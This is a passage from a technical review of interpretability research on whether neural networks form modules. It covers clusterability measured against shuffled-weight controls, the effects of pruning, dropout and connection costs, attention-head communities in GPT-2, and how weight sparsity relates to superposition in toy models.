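The comparison with shuffled copies is necessary because uneven weights create clusters on their own. If each neuron keeps only one connection, the network splits into small pieces wherever those connections are. A milder version of this effect appeared when Filan and colleagues trained networks on random noise with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Pruning 90% of the weights still lowered the n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34. The shuffled copies averaged 9.33, so sparsity accounted for all of the drop.

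With only 3,000 noise images, the networks could memorize the labels. After pruning, their n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffled copies, and all ten networks were more clusterable than every one of their copies. Relative clusterability therefore seems to come from learning rather than from the training procedure itself. But random labels have no natural subtasks, so a network can be more clusterable than its copies even if its clusters don't correspond to subtasks a person would recognize.

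### Pruning helps some networks more than others

The main experiments used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained on small images of handwritten digits or clothing and then pruned to 90% sparsity. Filan and colleagues chose pruning partly because biologists have suggested that pressure to use fewer connections makes living systems modular. They also tested L1 and L2 penalties (L2 penalizes squared weights) and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They repeated the experiments with a small CNN and with VGG, a larger CNN trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

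| Network and training method | N-cut before pruning: trained, shuffled | N-cut after pruning: trained, shuffled | Pruned networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 10.02, 10.17 | 8.88, 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout | 9.97, 10.30 | 8.35, 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, L2 | 9.64, 9.39 | 8.34, 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, L1 | 9.06, 6.50 | 10.06, 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
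| Small CNN, digits | 10.69, 10.67 | 10.46, 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, digits, dropout | 10.69, 10.70 | 10.27, 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs | 8.19, 3.82 | 8.13, 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, dropout | 8.84, 8.28 | 6.34, 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut in every row except L1. But in the small CNNs, it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies even more, so the pruned networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. VGG became relatively clusterable only with both dropout and pruning.

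Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while other ways of regularizing the weights had smaller effects. The effect of dropout is surprising because it might be expected to make each neuron rely on many others.

The L1 networks are the oddest case, with an n-cut of 10.06 against 2.72 for their shuffled copies. L1 regularization leaves a few large weights and many tiny ones. The large weights probably form isolated fragments when shuffled, but in a trained network they have to connect to carry information from input to output.

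Filan and colleagues also tested six unpruned ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the differences were small, from about 1% of the n-cut for three networks to 7% for ResNet-18.

Even the clusterable networks are far from separable. In the pruned MLPs with dropout, about 70% of a cluster's connection strength leaves the cluster, compared with about 86% in an untrained network. The 2020 version had a bolder title, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, but described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, half of the MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were less clusterable than all of their copies.

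The results were similar with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but with two clusters, no MLP was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. This may be because the best way to divide a layered network in two is to cut between layers, and shuffling weights within a layer does not change the total weight of the connections cut.

### Two images in one

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they put two narrow digits side by side in each image. In one version of the task, the digits were always the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, they were usually different and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second version favors separate processing because the network can recognize each digit on its own before combining the results.

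Pruned MLPs trained on the sum task had an n-cut of 8.46, well below the 9.18 of their shuffled copies. Those trained on the matching task had an n-cut of 8.92, only slightly below their copies' 9.04. When images of clothing replaced the digits, the gap between networks and copies was only slightly larger for the sum task (0.41) than for the matching task (0.35), and the networks trained on sums had the higher n-cut. Small CNNs received the two images in separate input channels instead of side by side. The sum task made them somewhat more clusterable, but after pruning none of them was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies.

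Another experiment went against the hypothesis. Filan and colleagues mixed images of digits with images of vertical lines, and the network had to count the lines. If different regions of the network specialized in the two kinds of image, the mixture should have produced the lowest n-cut. But its n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone.

### Training for a low cut

Filan and colleagues tried to induce clusters. Their first method adds the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues from spectral clustering to the loss, because a network is easier to divide when these eigenvalues are small.

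Doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights changes the graph but not the network's output. Training could therefore lower the penalty without reorganizing the network. Filan and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias have a fixed overall size.

Computing eigenvalues was slow, partly because of a coding problem the researchers noticed too late, so they tested the penalty only on small MLPs and shrunken images of digits.

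| Training | N-cut: trained, shuffled | Beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02, 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 7.11, 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 8.93, 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Eigenvalue penalty, then pruned | 5.51, 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

They describe the loss of accuracy from the penalty as small, which is true only of the unpruned networks. Those networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The pruned networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but the penalty lowered their accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

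The second method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplies those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About nine in ten connections link different tags, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1).

This worked much better in MLPs than in CNNs. After pruning, the n-cut on digits was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled copies, and accuracy was 98.3%, close to the usual 98.4%. With milder factors, it had little effect on small CNNs and did not make VGG more clusterable than its shuffled copies. Because the tags are random, the MLP result shows that MLPs can reach nearly their usual accuracy with clusters imposed in advance, but not that the clusters have distinct functions.

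### What the clusters do

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what clusters do in networks that were not specifically trained to be modular. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

The first test was ablation, which removes each piece and measures how much accuracy falls. The table shows two summaries for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. The Fisher statistic measures whether removing the pieces does more damage than removing their random groups in unusually many cases. It is about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups. The effect measure compares the damage from removing an average piece with the damage from removing a random group, and it is 1 when the two are equal.

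| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small CNN, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

All five networks had more highly important clusters than expected by chance. But in three of them, the average cluster mattered less than a random group of neurons. An effect measure of 0.68 corresponds to about half the damage seen with a random group. Clustering can therefore identify a few groups of neurons worth studying, but it doesn't reliably divide a network into parts that all matter.

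The second test measured coherence, or whether the neurons in a piece respond to related things. Hod and colleagues generated an image to activate each piece as strongly as possible, reasoning that one image can strongly activate a whole group only if its neurons detect similar features. In VGG-16, the pieces scored about 9% higher than random groups. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the average piece scored lower than random groups when the clusters came from the whole network's weights, but about twice as high when they came from correlations between activations.

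The pieces did not correspond to classes. Removing a piece usually spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group did. If a piece handled trucks, for example, removing it should hurt performance on trucks much more than on other classes.

Clusters may also contain neurons that duplicate one another, which would make the clusters coherent without giving them an interesting function. Hod and colleagues doubt that duplication fully explains their results. When they trained VGG without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should reduce duplication, its clusters still did as well or better on many of the measures.

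The clearest sign of specialization came from networks trained to add two digits in one image. Nearly all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more selectively than random groups. However, the task was designed to have two separable parts.

Researchers can show that a cluster matters without knowing what it does. In the 2020 paper, the researchers removed two pieces at once to try to trace how clusters depend on one another. If removing a piece made no difference once a later piece was gone, they inferred that the first piece's information had flowed through the later one. They found signs that pieces of the same cluster feed each other, but warned that their methods gave "almost no understanding of the specific function" of the modules. Hod and colleagues likewise present their tests as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study.

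A network may not have a single correct functional division. Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by the information they carry about the input and, separately, by their influence on the output. Methods based on the same criterion usually produced similar groups, but the groups differed greatly between the two criteria.

### Clusters in transformers

The networks above classify images or fit simple functions. In language models, researchers have looked for clusters among larger units. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds a graph of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2, linking two heads if the analysis selects at least one of the three channels between them. An algorithm that searches for the division with the highest *Q* (the score of structural modularity that Béna and Goodman also used) found five communities, with a *Q* of 0.283. Such a search also finds positive scores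 in random graphs, so this score alone is weak evidence of clusters.

A more informative result is that all five of GPT-2's induction heads, which help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, were in the same community in each of ten runs. Randomly assigning heads to communities of these sizes would produce this result in about 0.2% of cases. However, the communities do not perfectly match known functions. Two heads that copy names in the task with Mary and John were always in the same community as the induction heads, while a third never was.

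*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which introduces a different design for language models, reports that a graph with positive modularity appears in the model's weights during training. The graph has a densely connected core and a sparser periphery, so its parts may be hard to study separately.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained image networks and transformers to be clusterable. They measured clusterability as the share of a matrix's squared weights that lies within clusters. The first layer of the six-neuron example scores (16 + 16) / (16 + 16 + 1), or 0.97. Dividing the neurons at random into *k* clusters gives a score of 1/*k* on average. Spectral clustering with two clusters scored only about 0.6 on an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10.

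Golechha and colleagues divide the neurons of a layer into four equal blocks before training, rather than searching for clusters, and add a loss term that rewards a high clusterability score. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly, and every part of it was completely clusterable.

Clustering also made circuits smaller in a CNN trained on CIFAR-10. Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that wasn't needed to recognize a given class. The remaining circuits had 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Connections between blocks made up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing them can't directly explain the difference, and the network must have reorganized its circuits. Because the search for circuits took a lot of computation, they ran it only on simple image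 networks.

The blocks did not become more specialized. In the CNN, some blocks were both necessary and sufficient for one class, such as trucks, but so were some blocks in the ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions. Its blocks did not specialize in topics with or without the clustering term. The clustered Gemma also answered less accurately, although Golechha and colleagues write in their conclusion that clustering did not reduce overall performance.

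Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) presented an earlier version of the method under the title *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, but the 2025 paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", and suggests that the measure may work at the wrong level of detail. The loss also does not encourage each block to specialize in one subtask. It penalizes strong connections between blocks, and a network can avoid that penalty by having every block perform part of every subtask.

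## Networks trained with a cost on connections

Golechha and colleagues chose the blocks in advance and penalized only the connections between them. With a penalty on every connection, groups may or may not form during training. The idea comes from biology, where each connection between neurons uses energy and space, and longer ones use more. If evolution favors brains with less wiring, modules might form as a side effect.

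### Modules in simulated evolution

In simulated evolution, a program scores a population of random networks on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. An unchanging task usually produces networks without modules. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon obtained modules by alternating between tasks that combine the same subtasks in different ways. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues followed this up in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) with a model simple enough to solve with equations.

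It is unclear how many natural environments change in this way, or often enough to matter. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) therefore tested whether a connection cost could produce modules when the task never changes. Each network received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to answer whether there was an object on both the left and right halves. Certain patterns on each half counted as objects. The networks had at most 14 hidden neurons.

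One selection regime rewarded only the share of correct answers. The other also penalized the total squared length of the connections, but only a quarter of the time, because performance is presumably more important to survival. Each regime had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* (structural modularity) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
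| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that solve each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt to a new task | 65 | 3 |

For the last row, Clune and colleagues took networks that were already perfectly accurate and changed the task to detecting whether an object was on *either* side.

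Selecting for low connection cost as well as performance led to better performance. The cost pushed the population toward small, modular networks, which have fewer weights to get right. When the researchers searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity, they found networks that performed perfectly both with and without modules, but the ones with the lowest connection cost were modular. Selection for performance alone therefore does not favor modules.

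Some of the rise in *Q* is probably unrelated to the task. Clune and colleagues found that networks with low connection costs tend to be more modular even when their connections are random. The connection cost also raised *Q* on a task that requires information from all eight pixels and does not divide naturally into halves. Filan and colleagues used shuffled copies to control for this kind of effect. The split between left and right inputs is better evidence, since it never appeared without the connection cost.

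Selection against connections seems to matter more than mutations that remove them. When mutations deleted connections ten times as often as they added them, but selection ignored cost, the networks became neither sparser nor modular. A cost based on the number of connections instead of their length worked about as well. In similar simulations, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also arranges modules into a hierarchy when the task is hierarchical. But in the simulated gene networks of *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), sparseness mainly strengthened modularity that had another cause.

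### Neurons with positions

Evolution by random mutation is too slow for large networks. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added a connection cost to ordinary training instead. (Liu and Tegmark were later among the inventors of KANs.) Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training or BIMT, gives every neuron a position in space and minimizes

prediction loss + λ Σ *d* |*w*|

where *w* is a weight and *d* is the length of its connection. There is a similar penalty on the biases. Neurons in the same layer stand in a row, and *d* is the sideways distance between two neurons plus a fixed gap between the rows. If all the neurons in a layer had the same sideways position, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty.

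Training can weaken a long connection, but it can't easily move a neuron. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Each row has one neuron at position 0 and one at position 1, and the rows are 0.1 apart. The hidden neuron at 0 connects the input at 1 to the output at 1, and the hidden neuron at 1 connects the input at 0 to the output at 0. If all four weights are 1, each connection has a length of 1.1 and the total cost is 4.4. Swapping the hidden neurons would lower the cost to 0.4. But gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so it would have to build the short connections while the network still relied on the long ones, and the intermediate networks may have a higher loss.

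BIMT therefore also swaps neurons directly. Every 200 steps, it selects the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer. For each one, it finds the swap with another neuron in the layer that reduces the cost most, and exchanges the two neurons' incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping hidden neurons this way doesn't change the network's output.

Liu and colleagues compared the method's components on a small task with two outputs, *x*₁*x*₄ + *x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₁*x*₄ − *x*₂*x*₃. An L1 penalty alone made the network fairly sparse but not modular. The full method produced two visible parallel modules and a lower error than L1 alone.

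The structure was easiest to recognize in networks trained on formulas:

- For *y*₁ = *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and *y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³, which have no inputs in common, the network split into two parallel parts.
- For the three outputs *x*₁², *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃², one layer had only three active neurons, one for each square.
- For √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²), one layer had a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the root.

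In the less straightforward case of modular addition, the network received two numbers from 0 to 58 and had to give the remainder of their sum after division by 59. It formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, which suggests that each module supplies information the others lack. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to a majority vote, but if each module were usually right on its own, the other two could still settle most answers. Noise of about one millionth in the initial weights also changed the wiring of the later layers considerably, although the result still looked like a tree with a few branches.

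For handwritten digits, the researchers arranged the neurons in flat sheets. The network lost its connections to the edge pixels, which are always blank, and the output neurons for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other. These results suggest local organization, but they don't show that the network has separate parts for separate digits.

| Task | Ordinary training | BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with no common inputs (error) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
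| Sums of squares (error) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Square root (error) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the loss of performance modest or nonexistent. That is fair for the last two rows, but the error rose about eightfold on the sums of squares and elevenfold on the square root, though from very low levels.

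Much of the evidence for modules comes from looking at diagrams of the networks. These diagrams draw larger weights as thicker lines, so they look sparse partly because the thinnest lines are invisible. Inspecting a diagram is also practical for a few dozen neurons but not for a large language model. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the training method would work at larger scales.

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent to move neurons instead of swapping them. The networks recognize spoken digits, and their neurons communicate in brief spikes that take longer to reach more distant neurons. Modularity kept rising as a penalty on long connections grew stronger, whereas with a plain L1 penalty it peaked and then fell. Accuracy declined as either penalty grew stronger.

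### Five rules in one network

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, used an L1 penalty without neuron positions or swaps, and looked for modules in what the weights do rather than how they cluster. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five rules at once. The inputs are two seven-bit numbers, *a* and *b*. The network must output the last seven bits of *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*), with a separate block of outputs for each. They repeated the training 30 times for each penalty.

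To find the part of the network used for each rule, they set each of the 194,700 weights to zero in turn, recorded the average squared change in that rule's outputs as the weight's score, and restored the weight. For each rule, they then kept the top-scoring quarter of the weights in each matrix, except those whose removal had no real effect, and set all the others to zero. They did not change the biases.

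Without a penalty, the criterion for keeping weights leaves about a quarter of them in each part. With a strong L1 penalty, most weights have no measurable effect, so the parts are much smaller. In the main experiments, the smallest part for *a*(*a* + *b*) had about 1.1% of the weights. Parts from penalized networks also preserved their own rule better than parts from unpenalized ones.

A separate score measures how specialized the weights are. If *p*ᵣ is rule *r*'s share of a weight's total importance, the weight scores

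(Σ *p*ᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

which is 0 if it matters equally for all five rules and 1 if it matters for only one. A weight with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.6. The score for a layer is an average that gives important weights more influence.

In the deepest of the three blocks of hidden-layer weights, the median score at the end of training was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with an L1 strength of 5 (a coefficient of 1 in the training loss). Doubling the strength didn't raise it further. The score rose less in the second block, and the first block stayed relatively unspecialized at every strength. This pattern makes sense because all five rules use the same two input numbers but have separate outputs from the start, so weights close to the outputs are less likely to be shared by several rules.

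An L2 penalty had a weaker effect. The parts it left were larger and preserved their rules less well, and the deeper blocks were less specialized. Shi and colleagues attribute this to L2 shrinking weights without making them exactly zero. However, they report this comparison at only one coefficient, and the same coefficient penalizes small weights less under L2. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to an L1 penalty but only 0.01 to an L2 penalty, so a stronger L2 penalty might have done better.

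The parts also weren't perfectly selective. Shi and colleagues trained more networks in which one rule counted five times as much as the others. When that rule was *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*), accuracy improved on all five rules, and each part's relative accuracy was 16 to 19 percentage points higher on its own rule than on the other four. When it was *a*² or *b*², accuracy rose on that rule but fell on the others, and the parts were less selective. These differences are hard to judge because accuracy is the share of correct binary digits, and random guessing gets half of them right.

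### Reusing the parts

Shi and colleagues then tested whether they could recombine the parts without retraining. They ran the addition part, rounded its outputs to binary digits, and gave them to the multiplication part together with the original *a*. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 50, the sum is 150, whose last seven binary digits represent 22. Multiplying 22 by 100 gives 2,200, whose last seven binary digits represent 24, the same as those of 100 × 150. A second arrangement computed *a*² and *ab* with two parts and gave both results to the addition part.

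At L1 strengths of 5 and 10, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on *a*(*a* + *b*). They could exceed it because the full network made errors, and in its worst run it got only 78% of the binary digits right.

This is good evidence that the extracted parts retain their functions, but weaker evidence that the network itself has reusable modules. Each part is a separate copy of the network with most weights removed, and the researchers connected the copies themselves. The outputs have the same format as the inputs, so in principle anyone could chain two complete copies the same way. Recombination also worked in networks trained without any penalty on connections, although the parts were much larger.

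### Noise instead of a connection cost

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) obtained modules with a different regulariser, motivated by the observation that real neurons are noisier when they are more active. Their task has four inputs and four outputs, each output being a different nonlinear function of one input. An ordinary network with three hidden layers solves the task by mixing the inputs and later separating them again.

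Adding the same amount of noise to every neuron doesn't change this. Qian and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, such noise is equivalent to an L2 penalty. But when the noise grew with a neuron's activation, four separate channels appeared. Keeping *x*₁ and *x*₂ in separate neurons avoids extra error, because if one neuron carries both, a large *x*₂ makes it noisier and disturbs the output that depends only on *x*₁.

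The researchers then replaced the noise with a penalty that has a similar effect:

Σ *w*² *h*²

where *h* is the activation of the neuron that a connection comes from. A large weight costs little if its neuron is rarely active. This penalty also produced four channels, but it worked much better with a leaky version of ReLU than with functions that level off at high inputs.

Connections within each channel can remain dense, so modularity does not require each neuron to have few connections. Sparsity is also not enough to produce modularity, since an L1 penalty gave sparse wiring without modules in a simple linear network. Dropout is a form of noise that grows with activation, because switching off a neuron at random changes its output by the full size of its activation. It also produced modular wiring in Qian and colleagues' task. This kind of noise may also explain why dropout increased clusterability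 in the experiments of Filan and colleagues and of Lange and colleagues.

The method needs a lot of data. A network can learn that an output does not depend on *x*₂ only from examples that are close together but differ in *x*₂, and such examples become rarer as inputs are added. The number of examples required for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent functions.

### Separate wiring and separate functions

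None of these results justifies inferring separate functions from separate wiring. Béna and Goodman tested that inference directly, using two groups of neurons that each saw one digit. The groups specialized strongly only when *Q* was close to its maximum of 0.5, and *Q* is 0.49 with just six of the 625 possible connections between the groups in each direction. Three measures of specialization showed this pattern: how well each digit can be identified from each group's activity, how much accuracy falls when a group is removed, and how activity changes when one digit stays fixed.

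Scarcity strongly affected specialization. When both groups saw both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize two digits on its own. When each group saw only its own digit, specialization depended most on the number of connections between the groups. If there were many, specialization dropped while the network was running, as soon as the groups began to communicate.

These results may be too pessimistic for BIMT or evolved networks. Béna and Goodman imposed the division before training, whereas a connection cost lets the wiring adapt to the functions. Wiring that separates during training may do so because the functions have already separated. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) gives some support for this. Its networks were trained with a penalty on information shared between two groups of neurons, and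 functional specialization appeared before structural specialization. Without the penalty, neurons responded to mixtures of two memories, even though the task kept the memories independent.

A network can also use different weights for different functions without having structural modules. Shi and colleagues' specialization score depends only on which rules each weight affects, so it could be high even if the weights for different rules connected to the same neurons. This may be why L1 looks effective in their experiments but produced no structural modules on its own in the small tests by Liu and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues.

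The clearest separations were all in tasks whose subtasks were already separable: two halves of a retina, formulas with different inputs, five rules with their own outputs, or four unrelated functions. Qian and colleagues made the problem somewhat harder by blending two of the inputs, which their network unmixed in its first layer, but the task still consisted of four independent functions. Modular addition has no such obvious division, and the modules in that task depended heavily on one another.

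Subtasks in natural data are rarely fully independent. For example, Béna and Goodman note that a horse is more likely than a car to appear against a green background. When they made the two digits in their task match more often, so that recognizing one helped to predict the other, specialization declined, and at high correlations it did not develop.

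## Whether weight sparsity reduces superposition

A network that keeps its functions in separate parts can still have polysemantic neurons, which are usually explained by superposition. Weight sparsity might make features less likely to share neurons, because a neuron that represents many features tends to need many connections. But it might also make sharing more likely, because features that share a neuron can use the same connections.

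### Two features in one unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when sharing pays off. It takes a list of feature values *x*, compresses them into a smaller number of hidden units *h*, and then tries to reproduce them:

*h* = *Wx*, and then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* has one row per hidden unit and one column per feature. *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so the same weights store the features and read them back. The loss is the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, weighted by feature importance.

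The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden unit. Suppose the features are equally important and independent. Each is active with probability *p*, and when active, its value is uniformly random between 0 and 1. For now, the biases *b* are zero.

With *W* = [1, 0], the network stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second. The second feature is active with probability *p*, and its square averages 1/3 when it is active, so the expected error is *p*/3.

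With *W* = [1, −1], the features share the hidden unit with opposite signs. The unit holds *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If *x*₂ is 0.2 instead, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is off by 0.2. Each output is always off by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that value averages 1/6 when both features are active. Both are active with probability *p*², so the expected squared error, summed over both outputs, is 2 × *p*²/6, or *p*²/3.

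At *p* = 0.1, the error is 0.033 if the network stores one feature and 0.0033 if it stores both. Sharing therefore reduces the error tenfold, and at *p* = 0.01 it reduces it a hundredfold. Biases barely change this for rare features. The network could use a bias to output the missing feature's average value instead of zero, but at *p* = 0.1 that only reduces the one-feature error from 0.033 to 0.031.

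The ReLU is essential because it removes the negative value that one feature produces in the other's output. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in which each feature is either 0 or 1. No linear readout accounts for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

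Larger networks of this kind also fit more features into the same hidden units as the features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues trained one with two hidden units and five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that real networks are also noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse networks.

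### Adding a limit on weights

Now suppose that *W* can have only a certain number of nonzero weights.

| Hidden units | Nonzero weights | What the network does | Error at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stores one feature and drops the other | 0.033 |
| 1 | 2 | stores both features in the same unit | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 2 | gives each feature its own unit | 0 |

The last two rows have the same number of weights, but sharing neurons between features has no benefit in the last one. A limit on weights therefore removes the benefit of sharing only if the network can be made wider.

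In the first row, a tighter limit also prevents sharing, but only because the network gives up a feature. Less superposition isn't necessarily an improvement, since the network may represent fewer features. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which had 1,000 features, changing the strength of weight decay (an L2 penalty on weights) changed both the degree of superposition and the fraction of features that the network represented.

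Limiting the number of nonzero weights can also make units easier to interpret when there is no superposition. With two units and four nonzero weights, one unit could hold 0.71(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and the other 0.71(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The network would reproduce both features perfectly, but each unit would respond to both. Shi, Li and colleagues do not count this as superposition in their survey, because the features' directions are perpendicular. With only two nonzero weights, the network can't mix the features in this way without errors.

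The same reasoning suggests that a fixed number of weights favors a wide network. Connecting each of 100 features to all 10 units takes 1,000 weights, while giving each feature its own unit takes 100 weights but requires 100 units.

The toy network is an illustration and doesn't prove anything about large models. It only copies its inputs, whereas a neuron in a language model usually has to combine several inputs to compute a feature. There may also be more useful features than any practical number of neurons, in which case widening a network somewhat may not reduce the benefit of sharing neurons among features. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analyzed a version of the toy network that cubes its outputs instead of applying a ReLU. They proved that if there are enough very rare features, the maximum reduction in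 error for a network with *d* units grows in proportion to *d*³ with sharing, but only to *d* without it. Doubling the number of units therefore multiplies the maximum reduction by eight with sharing, but only by two without it.

In some cases, a limit on the number of weights even makes it better for features to share a unit. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a network that has to multiply each of two features by two. If the features share a unit with opposite signs, a single weight can double both. Suppose storing, doubling and reading out each take a separate layer. Sharing then requires five weights: two to store the features, one to double them and two to read them out. Keeping the features apart requires six. With a limit of five weights, the network has to share the unit or lose a feature, however many units it has.

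### Neurons that become polysemantic by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* how neurons can become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Their toy network resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden units as features, only one active feature at a time, and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Each feature begins with small random weights to all the units. Training strengthens these weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty weakens them all by the same amount. The largest weight therefore tends to outgrow the others until the feature uses only one unit.

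Two features may have their largest weight in the same unit. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and only one of them stays in the unit. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU hides the overlap and both features stay. With *n* features and *m* units, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a probability of about 1/(2*m*) of sharing a unit in this way. This gives roughly *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic units. For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic units when the network has 256 units, and 4 when it has 4,096. Training at widths in this range gave results close to the prediction.

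In this toy network, the argument also applies to an L1 penalty on weights. Only one feature is active at a time and its value is always 1, so the hidden activations equal that feature's weights, and penalizing the weights is equivalent to penalizing the activations.

A limit on the number of weights could plausibly have the same effect, though this is an inference that Lecomte and colleagues did not test. If a training method keeps only the largest weights, two features can each keep their largest weight in the same unit. Gao and colleagues' method lets removed weights return, so the features could separate later. But training will separate them only if sharing a unit increases the loss. In the two-feature example, the increase is *p*²/3, or about 0.0000003 when *p* is 0.001.

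Lecomte and colleagues assume that features never occur together, so this kind of sharing doesn't increase the loss in their network. This assumption is the main weakness of their argument, because if features sometimes occurred together, separating them would lower the training loss.

The effect of an L1 penalty also depends on the network. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that, in a different toy model, too weak a penalty on activations led to more polysemantic solutions, while too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task. Starting the network with negative biases worked about as well as the best penalty. Both studies suggest that polysemanticity depends partly on how training starts, not only on the number of neurons.

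Neurons can also appear to share features because training stopped too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network with 20 features and 20 hidden units. The results for rare features looked like superposition after 1,500 training steps, but after 8,000 steps every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. Rare features take longer to learn because few training examples contain them. Comparisons between sparse and dense models can go wrong in the same way if one needs more training than the other.

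### More neurons, same number of weights

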